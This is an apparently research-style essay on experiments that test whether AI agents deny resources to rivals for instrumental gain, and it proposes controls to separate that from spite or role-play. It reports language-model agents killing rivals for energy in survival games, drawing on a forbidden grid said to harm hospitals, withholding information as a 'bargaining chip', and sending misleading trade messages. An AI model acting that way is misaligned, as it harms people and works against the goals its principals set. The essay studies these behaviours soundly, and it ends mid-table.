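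The remedy is to deduct points from the agent for each shot. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) describes a precedent in a related game called Cleanup, where an agent loses one point when it fires a penalty beam and the target loses 50. Only the shooter's deduction is useful here, because it depends only on the shooter's own action and so keeps the shooter's reward independent.

The penalty for shooting has to be smaller than the value of a useful hit. Suppose two agents would otherwise share the apples equally, and a hit rival stays away for 25 steps. If an apple grows every two steps, 12.5 apples grow in that time, and removing the rival gains the shooter about 6.25 of them. If an apple grows only every 50 steps, the average gain is a quarter of an apple. With a penalty of 0.2 points per shot, the two hits needed to remove a rival lose the shooter at least 0.4 points. The agent should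 therefore fire in the richer patch but not in the poorer one. Without a penalty, an agent in the poorer patch might fire for the small gain or because it has nothing better to do. With the penalty, neither reason is enough, so continued firing there needs another explanation.

A penalty for firing can also prevent agents from learning to aim, since beginners mostly miss. Introducing the penalty after agents have learned to hit one another would avoid this. Researchers can also give agents a second beam that looks the same but does nothing. An agent that fires only because it is idle should use both beams about equally often, while an agent that fires to remove its rival should prefer the one that works.

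### Scarcity that the agents cause

In Gathering the experimenter sets the supply, whereas in Perolat and colleagues' common-pool game it depends on how the agents harvest. An empty spot has a 10% chance per step of growing an apple when there are more than four apples nearby, a 1% chance when there are only one or two, and no chance when there are none. Agents that strip an area therefore leave it bare until the next episode.

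The agents stopped firing while apples were plentiful and started again once their own harvesting had made apples scarce. Apples were plentiful for roughly the first 900 episodes of training. At the low point that followed, the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. They began to remove rivals after about 1,500 episodes, at first when apples were very scarce and later "in situations of greater and greater abundance".

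Idle time doesn't easily explain this later firing, because an agent surrounded by apples gives some up whenever it stops to aim. The agents may have learned to fire when apples were scarce and kept the habit when apples became more plentiful. But the firing could also be instrumental, because when B eats now, fewer apples grow later for A. A patch that is currently full therefore isn't plentiful in the sense the test requires. Scarcity also increased alongside the agents' skill and training time, so the change over time can't be attributed to scarcity alone. An experimenter could separate these effects by setting the growth rate directly and training separate agents at each rate.

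Perolat and colleagues compared agents that used the beam with agents that didn't, in groups with different numbers of each. By the end of training, an agent that fired always earned more than one that didn't, although the group as a whole did best when seven of its members never fired. Denial therefore benefited the individual agent, but that alone doesn't establish why the agent does it.

Scarcity also matters more when a resource is easy to guard. Perolat and colleagues built maps with walled regions. Agents' harvests were much more unequal when each region had a single entrance than when there were extra entrances or no walls. The first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the harvest for a long time. It eventually lost this advantage on a map with equal regions, but on a map where one region was richer than the rest, the others never caught up. If an experiment finds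 no denial under scarcity, researchers should therefore check that agents could have excluded anyone. Instrumental denial should also decline as guarding becomes harder, even if the supply stays the same, and researchers can test this by varying the number of entrances.

### Language models running out of energy

Language-model agents usually receive no reward during scarcity experiments. The prompt describes a world in which they need energy to stay active, and the experimenter records what they do.

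*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) uses a grid world modelled on Sugarscape, a simulation of agents that compete for food. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and an agent that runs out dies. Agents can share energy, or kill another agent and take its energy. In the most extreme test, two agents stand next to each other with 20 units each, and the grid has no energy sources. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials. With the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added to the prompt, it attacked in 16.7%.

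These percentages come from very few trials. Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number, but every percentage they report for this test is a multiple of one sixth, and the standard deviations match six trials per condition. With six trials, GPT-4o would have attacked in five without the sentence and in one with it. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time (Fisher's exact test), and GPT-4o was only one of eight models tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials with either prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in half without the sentence and in none with it, and the other five models never attacked.

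Masumori and Ikegami conclude that GPT-4o's aggression may come from a real survival instinct, since it mostly disappeared when the model was told it was playing. If the drop is real, it could be explained at least as well by the model acting out the scene. Telling the model it was playing didn't change the energy or what an agent stood to lose or gain by attacking, so an agent that attacked because it had worked out the benefit should have attacked in both conditions.

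The test also can't show that scarcity caused the attacks, because it had no matching condition with two adjacent agents and plentiful energy. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also sometimes attacked in a larger simulation where energy sources regrew, but too much else differed for a direct comparison. The killer also gets its victim's energy, so an attack takes a resource as well as denying it. The prompt stated that agents could kill others "to get their energy", which names both the hostile act and its payoff.

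GPT-4o is now several generations old, so its rate of attack is mainly of historical interest. More recently, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) placed five agents in a shared fishery with three levels of supply: abundant, just enough for all five to survive, and too little for all five to survive by fishing alone. How readily the agents sacrificed one another depended on scarcity and, again, on a single sentence of framing. Resources saved beforehand could make the agents much less inclined to exile a member.

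That last result fits instrumental exclusion well, because a reserve removes much of the need to send anyone away. But the goal may not have been selfish. When the fishery can't feed five and there is no reserve, sending one agent away could save the other four, so an agent that cared only about the group might also vote for exile. Giving each agent its own reserve, instead of a shared one, might help separate selfish motives from concern for the group.

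### Taking more than enough

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) includes the abundant condition that the Sugarscape test lacks. Four copies of the same model try to survive for 13 turns, and each needs 12.5 units of power to do so. They can draw on a shared battery or on a forbidden power grid, which gives 10 units per use. According to the prompt, the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and using it directly harms people. Each agent starts with 30, 15 or 10 units, depending on the condition, and the battery holds the same amount as one agent's starting supply. Survival is at risk only in the 10-unit condition, and even then all four agents can survive if each draws 2.5 units from the battery.

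| Model | 30 units at the start | 15 units | 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

*Average number of times the four agents used the forbidden grid, over ten runs, for five of the eleven models*

Mohammadi and Yavari conclude that scarcity makes many models behave less ethically. The averages rise for the first three models, but more than half of each rise comes between 30 and 15 units, where the agents can survive without drawing any power. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the grid 9.6 more times when its supply fell from 30 to 15, but only 1.7 more times when it fell from 15 to 10. DeepSeek's average fell at the last step. If these models had been responding to a threat to their survival, the increase should have come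 when the supply dropped below 12.5.

When o4-mini's agents started with 30 units, they each drew about 66 more from the grid, although they already had more than twice what they needed to survive. This suggests hoarding, but the experiment doesn't measure denial of a rival, because the grid is unlimited and the people who suffer are outside the game.

The models may do this because they have a learned preference for accumulating power, or because they misjudge their needs. In one published log, an agent running on Gemini 2.0 Flash has 16 units on turn 5 and calls this "dangerously low", though it was enough for more than the whole game. The prompt could also be a cause. It tells every agent that its primary goal is to survive by maintaining its power, and that talking uses up "precious power", even when the agent has far more than it can use. An agent could easily take this as a reason to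 keep collecting. Asking the model in a separate run how many turns its power would last would at least show whether it could have worked out that it had enough.

Newer models have since replaced all those in this experiment. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) used newer but small open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Five agents earn energy by answering exam questions, called jobs, and lose energy for every word they generate. Agents that succeed at the same job split its reward. In the competitive condition, the prompt tells each agent to maximise its own energy. This is an independent reward despite the condition's name, because it doesn't depend on how much energy the other agents have.

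Hansen and colleagues created scarcity by cutting the number of jobs per round from 12 to 6. In a separate experiment, agents could pay 10 units to sabotage a job, so that anyone who attempted that job would earn nothing. Only one agent did this, four times, all in the competitive condition.

The agents had little to gain from sabotage, so its low rate is only weak evidence that the models don't deny resources to their rivals. Sabotage destroys a job's reward instead of saving it for the saboteur, and it uses up an action that could have earned between 200 and 800 units. With 12 jobs for five agents, the rivals could also choose another job. Sabotage might help in the long run if a rival ran out of energy and stopped competing, but a purely instrumental agent would rarely find it worthwhile. The low rate is therefore what we would expect under the instrumental account, and the four cases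 that did occur are harder to explain than the lack of more. A useful follow-up would combine sabotage with scarcity and let the saboteur reserve a job for itself.

Gallego used Gathering, with a fixed apple supply, to test two newer and much larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote a program to play the game, ten copies of the program played together, and the model then revised it to increase their average score. When the models received only this score, they wrote elaborate combat routines that wasted actions. When they also received measures such as equality and peace, they wrote programs that divided the map into territories and didn't attack. Removing another copy of the program generally lowers the average score, so the combat routines didn't serve the assigned goal. The routines may have been a mistake, or the models may have associated Gathering with shooting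 rivals, since the game has been in the research literature since 2017. Repeating the task with faster apple growth, and with the game's name and familiar details removed, could help distinguish these explanations.

### What else changes with the supply

Cutting the supply changes more than the value of denial, and some of the other changes can produce the same pattern.

With fewer apples, agents crowd around the ones that remain. A shot fired at random is then more likely to hit someone, so hits could increase with scarcity even if nobody aimed more often. Abundance can also bring agents together by keeping more of them alive. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world of language-model agents, aggression and territorial behaviour were higher under abundance than under the other resource conditions. The agents may have met more often, or they may tend towards aggression for reasons other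 than hunger. Counting hostile acts per step with a rival within reach, rather than per episode, would help distinguish these explanations.

Scarcity also slows learning. After 40 million steps, an agent in a poor environment has eaten far fewer apples than one in a rich environment, so it may have learned less. An experimenter can compare the agents twice, once after the same number of training steps and once after the same number of apples eaten. If denial differs in only one comparison, the difference may reflect how much the agents have learned.

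Changing scarcity can also make the task easier or harder. The Energy Society's agents used less energy per round when there were fewer jobs, partly because they used less on deciding what to do. Two of the small models became more efficient in the cooperative condition, perhaps because a shorter list made the best jobs easier to find. Scarcity may also make agents careless. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), the odds that a trading agent would send a misleading or otherwise misaligned message were 58% higher when its stock was low. The link was weaker when other models judged the messages, and with the core panel of three judges it was small enough to be due to chance. According to the paper, the agents might have been lying to obtain goods or failing to check their facts under pressure. Similarly, a busy agent in a denial experiment might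 shut gates by mistake, so experimenters should record whether harmless errors also increase with scarcity.

The experimenter can avoid many of these problems by lowering how much the agents can use instead of raising the supply. In the blocking example, a supply of 8 is scarce when each agent can gather 10 units, and sharing gives each of them 4. If each agent can gather only 4, the same supply is enough for both, and blocking only reduces what A gathers by one unit. The apples stay in the same places, and agents that share still earn 4 units each. Under a relative reward, A would still gain 3 points by blocking. If denial falls both when the experimenter adds apples and when the agents need fewer, crowding or slow learning is unlikely to explain both results.

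With language models, the experimenter also has to separate the actual supply from the story the prompt tells about it. The prompt for the Survival Arena, a simulated world in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), gives the agents their current resources but no advice on strategy, cooperation or survival. The amount of food that grows back each turn is a separate setting, so an experimenter can change the supply without rewriting the story. A stronger design would vary both, with half the prompts describing a famine and half a good harvest, and the actual supply scarce in some runs of each and plentiful in others. Every prompt would state the true quantities so that the agent didn't have to infer them from the story. An agent that denies its rival food for instrumental reasons should respond to those quantities. An agent that is acting out the story should hoard in the famine even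 when food is plentiful, and share after the good harvest even when food is scarce.

The newest models may not deny their rivals anything under any of these conditions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, for example, never interfered in Kanchi's experiments. If a model never interferes, whether the resource is scarce or plentiful, researchers can't tell whether its denial would depend on the supply.

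## Breaking the link between a rival's loss and the agent's gain

Changing the supply also changes how crowded, hungry and practised the agents are. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping the supply and the reward fixed and changing only what happens to the food that A withholds from B. An agent that denies its rival food in order to eat more should stop once denial no longer gets it extra food, even if food is still scarce.

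### Ways to break the link

In the simplest version, already included in the blocking example with a supply of 8, the environment destroys the four units that A withholds from B. A faces the same scarcity as before but can't relieve it by blocking.

Some agents may react to the destruction itself, though. A language model, for instance, may avoid waste. In another version, A eats apples and B drinks water, and the apples and water are behind the same gate. The patch holds four apples, so A eats as much as it did when sharing. Shutting the gate still leaves B with nothing, but A has no use for the water. This version works only if A can tell that B doesn't eat apples.

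The experimenter can also give B four units from a separate store whenever A blocks it. This breaks the link at the other end, because A still gains the food but B no longer loses anything. An instrumental agent should carry on blocking, while an agent that only wants B to go short should stop. (In games where denial helps by weakening the rival, so that it competes less later, resupplying the rival removes that benefit too, and the instrumental agent should stop as well.)

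Finally, an object can take B's place, such as a leak that drains four units unless A shuts the gate, or a statue that takes nothing. With the statue, the patch again holds only four units.

| What the experimenter changes | A values its own result | Own result minus B's | Own result, plus 2 for blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +3 | +7 | +5 |
| The environment destroys withheld units | −1 | +3 | +1 |
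| B needs a different resource | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| A separate store makes up B's loss | +3 | +3 | +5 |
| A leak replaces B | +3 | +3 | +5 |
| A statue replaces B | −1 | −1 | +1 |

*Change in what A values when it blocks instead of leaving the gate open*

An agent that values only its own result should block in exactly the three cases where blocking gets it more food. If it also likes blocking, it should block in all six. The separate store can't distinguish an independent reward from a relative one here, because the extra food is reason enough to block under both. Making A give up five units to block, instead of one, does distinguish them. An agent with an independent reward should then never block. An agent with a relative reward should still block when B really goes without, for a gain of 3, but not when the store makes up B's loss, because it would then lose 1.

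The objects help test explanations that these sums leave out. An agent that has learned to deprive rivals, rather than to shut gates, should block B even at a loss but ignore the statue. A language model acting out a rivalry should stop blocking when the leak replaces B, although the leak takes as much food. If the gate merely swings shut behind A, it will close about as often in every version.

As with supply, finding out why an existing agent blocks requires freezing it and making the change at test time, and the agent can respond only if it knows that something has changed. Suppose a red light means that food behind a shut gate rots. If A trained beside B with the light sometimes on, it might just learn two habits and a cue. A should instead learn what the light means while alone, and meet the light and B together for the first time in the test. (The logic is close to that of outcome devaluation,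 a method from animal learning that the next section describes.)

### Intention on a causal graph

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) provides a formal basis for these controls. It defines an agent as intending to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if Alice's car were sure to burn anyway, so the loss of the car was a side effect.

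The formal version uses a graph whose nodes are the agent's decision, its utility and the events in between, with an arrow wherever one node directly affects another. Functions and probabilities attached to the graph specify how large the effects are. For the blocking example with an independent reward, the main path is

A's decision → B's intake → food left for A → A's intake → A's utility.

Another arrow, from the decision to A's intake, represents the unit that A gives up. A relative reward adds an arrow from B's intake directly to A's utility, and a liking for blocking adds one from the decision directly to A's utility. The reward audit holds A's intake fixed, which closes the main path, so if A's return still changes with B's intake, the reward function contains the direct arrow from B's intake. Destroying the withheld units removes the arrow from B's intake to the food left for A and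 leaves the reward unchanged.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. The same condition applies to an *instrumental control incentive*, which they take from earlier work by Everitt and others. An agent has such an incentive over B's intake if choosing its effect on that intake separately from all its other effects would change the agent's utility. Unlike intention, which concerns why a particular agent chose its policy, the incentive concerns what would benefit an optimal agent. Once the environment destroys withheld units, a path from B's intake to A's utility remains under a relative reward but not under an independent one. Under an independent reward, A therefore can't intend B's loss if it understands the situation.

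A path is not proof of intention, however. For any graph with such a path, Ward and colleagues show only that *some* choice of functions and probabilities would make the outcome intended. To establish intention in a given case, we have to compare policies. Let π be the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative. The agent intends an outcome of π if

E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π̂, with the outcome held at its value under π],

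provided that no smaller set of outcomes would be enough. The definition allows for sets because an agent can have several reasons that are insufficient alone, as when someone gives to charity partly to help, partly to look good and partly for the tax deduction.

In the blocking example, A gets 7 units by blocking. If A leaves the gate open but B's intake stays at zero, A gets all 8 without having to block. Since 8 is more than 7, A would leave the gate open, which shows that it normally blocks in order to make B go without. An agent with the relative reward gets the same two numbers, because B has nothing in either case. But an agent that adds 2 for blocking values it at 9 rather than 7, so it would shut the gate even on a rival that was certain to get nothing. Guaranteeing B's loss therefore reveals a reward for blocking itself, but can't distinguish instrumental denial from relative reward.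 To separate those two, an experiment also needs a test that breaks the link between B's loss and A's food.

Agents usually don't have a readable utility function, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. The experimenter fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. This definition agrees with the first if the agent behaves optimally under every such change and switches policies only for a strictly higher utility. Trained agents often don't meet these conditions, but the test can still be informative. In CoinRun, a video game, researchers trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level. When they put a coin directly in front of it, the agent still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

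A sentence added to a language model's prompt to fix the outcome can also affect its behavior for other reasons. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. The refusal therefore need not mean that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4 and stopped because the user already knew. Similarly, a model that stops blocking after reading that withheld food will be destroyed may have stopped because of the harm, rather than because it would no longer benefit. A fair comparison would mention destruction in both prompts. The prompt in which the model gets the withheld food would also say that a similar amount of spoiled food elsewhere is destroyed.

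### Taking control of one agent

Garbus and Pollack (2023), in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a trained agent's conduct was deliberate by controlling another agent themselves. Four agents gather fruit and greens by day and spend the night around a campfire, because they lose reward in the dark. An agent gets 1 point for eating both foods in the same step and 0.1 for eating only one. Agents also get points for picking newly grown food, but no part of the reward is based on another agent's result. They can put food down and pick it up, and in four of the first five training runs they formed pairs that traded fruit for greens.

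The fifth run went differently. Blue and orange both had fruit, pink had greens, and the fourth agent had gathered both foods for itself. Pink put down some greens, orange left to collect them, and pink and blue then traded undisturbed. This happened in every test of the finished agents. To find out whether it was a coincidence, Garbus and Pollack took control of pink and withheld the greens from orange. Orange then got in the way of the trade by stepping onto the cell where blue had put down a fruit for pink. From there, it could pick up the fruit before pink arrived.

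The takeover exposed behaviour that pink's offering prevented in normal play, which showed that orange's usual restraint depended on the offering. But orange may simply have wanted the food. It lacked greens, so it had reason to stay near where pink was about to put some down, and taking them would be theft for its own use rather than denial. Making food that pink and blue put down vanish whenever orange touched it would help test this. If orange had learned this beforehand, it would have no reason to stand in the way for the food's sake. Giving orange greens from a separate store would test the same explanation by removing its need for pink's.

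Withholding the offering also changed two things at once, because orange got no greens and a human was moving pink. A control run in which the human steers pink but still makes the offering would separate the two effects. A similar arrangement arose in three of ten later runs with unequal supplies of the two foods, so the fifth run wasn't unique. However, Garbus and Pollack describe the takeover only for that run.

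In the other four runs, the researchers made agents cheat, either by taking back an offer or by grabbing food without giving any. The partner always withdrew its own offer in time. They also paired each agent with a member of the other pair by keeping its usual partner away from the campfire. Some of these new pairs traded nearly as much as possible, some traded half a unit, and many traded nothing. The agents could recognise one another because each appeared in a separate channel of the others' observations. Similarly, if A stops blocking when an experiment replaces its rival B with a newcomer or an object, A may have responded to the lost benefit, or it may never have learned what to do beside anyone but B. The experimenter can test for this by swapping in a stranger that competes for the same food. An instrumental agent that understands the situation should block the stranger too.

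### Withholding information that costs nothing to share

Language models sometimes withhold a resource even when they gain nothing directly by it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten copies of one model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each require four pieces of information. Other agents hold most of the pieces, and a public directory lists who has what. Sending a piece is free, and the sender keeps a copy. Agents earn $10,000 for each task they submit, but all are instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. Withholding a piece therefore works against the assigned goal and has no direct effect on the agent's own earnings.

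Scripted agents completed 204 tasks on average by always asking, sharing and submitting. To find out why models fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. The models mainly had to decide whether to share when requests were automatic, and only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks when sharing was automatic. In separate runs, the researchers spelled out the best policy in the prompt or paid the sender $1,000 for each piece shared.

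| Model | Unaided | Automatic requests | Automatic sharing | Policy spelled out | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |

*Tasks completed, as a percentage of the scripted agents' total, for five of the eight models*

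Yadav and colleagues conclude that the first three models could do the work but actively withheld information, but automatic requests probably overwhelmed o3-mini instead. They cut its output from 50% to 17%, and extra requests alone shouldn't make a model less willing to share. The share of requests that it answered fell from 95% to 77%, but the share of finished tasks that it submitted fell further, from 95% to 61%. Failing to submit a task for which it already has every piece isn't withholding information. Its written thoughts also contained almost no mention of withholding or leverage.

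The evidence of deliberate withholding is much stronger for o3. About 39% of its thoughts matched search patterns for explicit withholding, leverage or putting its own needs first, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The bonus nearly tripled its output, which suggests that it could have shared more without it. But competence seems to matter too. Although the bonus rewarded only sharing, o3 went from answering 60% of requests to just 69%, while it went from submitting 45% of finished tasks to 77%.

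The prompt included a board showing everyone's revenue, which could have encouraged o3 to try to beat the other agents. When Yadav and colleagues removed the board, along with public messages and the agents' memory of their own thoughts, o3's output rose from 34 tasks to 42, a difference well within the noise, and it answered slightly fewer requests. This gives little support to a motive based on rank. The talk of bargaining suggests instead that o3 held information back to get something for it. That motive would be instrumental, even if the strategy was poor. The strategy may not have been completely irrational for an agent that cared about its own revenue, because its nine partners were also copies of o3, and some of them may have shared only in return.

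A better test would place a single o3 agent among nine scripted agents that always share. o3 would then gain nothing by trading information, and it could infer this from the first few rounds. If it still withheld information, a competitive habit would be a better explanation than bargaining. All eight models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Spite in people and chimpanzees

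Economists have long used this kind of control to separate spite from self-interest. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) put 116 people into groups of four. Everyone won money by betting, and two people in each group also received gifts. Each person could then pay to "burn" the others' money, at a price of 0.02 to 0.25 units per unit burned. Nobody could keep the burned money, just as A can't eat food that the environment destroys. Even so, 62.5% of the subjects burned some, and the average subject lost almost half of their earnings.

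Zizzo and Oswald checked whether people had understood that they couldn't gain by burning others' money. When they excluded those who seemed confused, the share who burned stayed at 62%. The price didn't affect whether people burned, but they burned less at the highest price, averaging about 525 units against 940 at the lower prices. They mostly targeted the richest, and those who had received no gift especially targeted money that others had been given. So some of the burning may have come from a sense of fairness rather than a wish to harm. Language models may react to inequality in the same way, so an experiment with them should start both agents with equal stocks or vary who has more.

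People may also burn others' money because they expect others to burn theirs. One subject wrote that he knew the others would "fry" him, so he fried them first. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo dealt with this by carrying out only one person's decision, chosen at random after everyone had decided. If your decision is carried out, nobody else's can hurt you, so you have no attack to respond to. Almost half of the subjects still burned money. For artificial agents, the equivalent is a rival that can't attack, which a fair test in Gathering also needs. A trained agent may need experience with such a rival first, because it might otherwise respond to attacks that it met in training. In some conditions of *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo, 2000), people could also redistribute or steal money, which restores the link between another's loss and one's own gain. Experiments on artificial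 agents should include conditions with and without this link.

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) removed the fairness motive as well. Forty students earned money by rating advertisements, and the two members of each pair could expect to earn the same. After each round, they could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's earnings, at no cost or gain to themselves. They destroyed something in 8.5% of decisions when their partner could see what they had done, and in 39.4% when random losses helped to hide it. The amount destroyed didn't noticeably depend on how much the student had earned. Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the destruction to a pleasure in being nasty, though they accept that some students may have wanted to be ahead or to strike first.

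Unpenalized destruction works less well as a test for trained agents. If an action doesn't affect an agent's reward, training gives the agent no reason to take it or avoid it, so the rate of destruction could settle at any level. A small penalty, as in the blocking example, makes pointless denial informative. Hiding the act from the rival is more useful, because an agent that spares its rival only when the rival can see it may be avoiding retaliation. A language model that detects signs that an experimenter is testing it may also behave like the students whose partners could see them.

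Hiding an act can also change how people feel about it. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009), players met only once and had to pay to destroy their partner's money. They did so more often when chance might have destroyed it anyway. Players who only wanted their partner to be poorer should have been less willing to pay in that case, since the money might have vanished without their help. Abbink and Herrmann argue that being nasty has a moral cost, which is lower when chance is involved. So when an experimenter fixes an outcome or makes it more likely, a change in behaviour can show intention only if it is in the predicted direction.

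Many laboratories have found similar results. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people destroyed others' earnings in about 30% of cases where they had no financial reason to. They did so less often when others could observe them and, in the burning and joy-of-destruction games, when they had to pay to do it. A language model that occasionally pays to harm a rival is behaving as people sometimes do, and may have learned this from them.

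Chimpanzees seem to be less spiteful. In *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful* (Jensen, Call and Tomasello, 2007), a chimpanzee could collapse the table that held another's food but gained no food by doing so. The chimpanzees did this to partners that had stolen their food, but not merely because a partner had ended up with food and they had not. The design separates a reaction to having less from a reaction to what the other did, and it is easy to adapt for artificial agents. Before A gets a chance to block B at a loss to itself, B could take four of A's apples in some episodes, and a leak could move the same four apples to B in others. An agent that wants to be ahead should block equally often after both. An agent that has learned to retaliate should block mainly after the theft, and a test with a rival that never takes anything from the agent would miss the retaliation.

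## Testing trained agents with new goals or with the reward withdrawn

A reward ablation changes the reward before an agent learns. After training, an experimenter can also give the agent a different goal, or stop its reward, and see whether it keeps denying resources to others. Both tests help show whether the agent learned that denying resources brings it some benefit or just learned to do it as a habit.

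### Three training goals and two held-out ones

Suppose a patch behind a gate holds eight units each of apples, wood, water, shells and stones. At the start of an episode, A sees a sample of one good and earns a point for each unit of that good it collects. If the gate is open, B takes four units each of apples, wood and water but has no use for shells or stones. Shutting the gate keeps B out, but A then collects one unit fewer, as in the blocking example. So when A wants apples, it gets 4 points with the gate open and 7 with the gate shut. When it wants shells, it gets 8 points with the gate open and 7 with the gate shut.

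The experimenter trains A on apples, wood and shells, then freezes it and tests it with water and stones. Denial would gain A three units of water but lose it a stone. Even if A makes the best choice for all three training goals, it could have learned any of these rules:

| What A learned | Apples | Wood | Shells | Water (held out) | Stones (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the gate if B would take what A wants | Shut | Shut | Open | Shut | Open |
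| Shut the gate unless the goal is shells | Shut | Shut | Open | Shut | Shut |
| Shut the gate only for apples or wood | Shut | Shut | Open | Open | Open |

If A follows the first rule, it denies selectively, and for a good where training never reinforced denial. This means-end flexibility is what the strongest of the three claims about instrumental denial requires. Under the second rule, shutting the gate has become A's default, with shells as a learned exception, which suggests a taste for denial. Under the third, the training result was local, because A learned what to do for two goods and nothing more general. (If A shut the gate for stones but not for water, it would probably be confused about the new goals.)

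Training on shells gives A practice at leaving the gate open. Without it, A could score perfectly in training by always shutting the gate, and it would be unsurprising if A also shut it under both held-out goals. The shell episodes also let A watch B take water, although nothing in A's training rewards it for noticing. So if A leaves the gate open when it wants water, it may have learned to vary its use of the gate without learning that B takes water.

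Testing a single agent on two held-out goals gives weak evidence, because an agent that tossed a coin for each goal would produce the selective pattern one time in four. The experimenter can get stronger evidence by training a separate agent for each of the six ways to hold out one of the three goods that B takes and one of the two that it ignores. Each combination leaves three goods for training. If all six agents deny selectively, chance is a poor explanation, since it would produce that result only once in 4,096 runs of the whole experiment.

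A could also pass the test by following a simple cue. In training, shutting the gate was useful exactly when B collected the same good as A, so A may shut it whenever their goods match. Another held-out goal can separate this cue from usefulness. Suppose the patch also holds 20 berries, both agents collect berries, and each can carry only ten. There are enough for both, so an agent that follows the cue should shut the gate, while an instrumental agent should leave it open. A first needs some experience with large patches, which it can get alone.

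### Keeping the skill of denying equal

A may fail to deny B water because it is worse at using the gate when it is looking for water. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this problem by first running standard capability tests, then rearranging the agent's grid in ways that keep the task equally difficult. The same approach works here. One gate should protect all the goods, so that denial is the same action whatever A wants. The goods should change position from episode to episode, but each should have the same average distance from A, have the same average distance from the gate, and take equally long to collect.

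A should also practise using the gate without connecting it to any good. In separate training episodes with no sample and no rival, A could earn a point for shutting the gate when a bell rings. After the main test, the experimenter rings the bell once while A is looking for water and once while it is looking for stones. If A shuts the gate equally quickly both times, skill doesn't explain a difference in its behaviour between the two searches when no bell rings. The practice could create a habit of shutting gates, so the comparison needs a copy of A that had the bell training but never met B.

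The experimenter should also check that A understands the goal. If A has never been shown a stone as a sample, it may respond as if shown an apple, and shutting the gate would then still be instrumental, as a way to get apples. The experimenter can detect this by testing A alone on the patch, where it should gather about as many stones when shown a stone as apples when shown an apple. A can learn to match samples beforehand with dozens of other goods.

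Language models usually understand a new goal but may not give up the old one. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift, switched models managing a stock portfolio between goals such as raising profits and cutting emissions, then examined what they took their goal to be. When the goal they stated had drifted from the assigned one, it was almost always a hybrid, such as building a portfolio that balanced both. A model switched from apples to stones could similarly keep some interest in apples and shut the gate because of it.

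Held-out goals are hard to find for a language model, but an experimenter can still find out what further training added. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recommend comparing a changed machine, over repeated runs, with an identical copy that didn't go through the same history. Suppose a model trained on apples, wood and shells denies B water selectively. If the copy without that training does so just as often, the flexibility came from earlier training. If the copy leaves the gate open in every case, the new training taught the model something it could apply to water.

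### Averaging over many goals

The instrumental convergence thesis concerns far more than two new goals. For optimal agents in a small world, a computer can average over hundreds of them. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, did this for two agents in a maze with 31 cells. They measured the value of each situation with a quantity called POWER, which Turner and colleagues had defined for a single agent:

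POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the return an agent gets from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward in s itself, and E averages over randomly drawn reward functions. POWER therefore measures how well an agent in s can expect to do later if its goal could be almost anything. The factor in front converts the result into an average reward per step.

The two agents, H and A, stand for a human and a powerful AI. H first learns the best policy for each of its reward functions in a fixed environment. The researchers then freeze those policies, and A learns its best response to each of them. They drew the two agents' rewards independently, so knowing one agent's goal reveals nothing about the other's. They then correlated H's POWER with A's across all the pairs of positions the agents could occupy:

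| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
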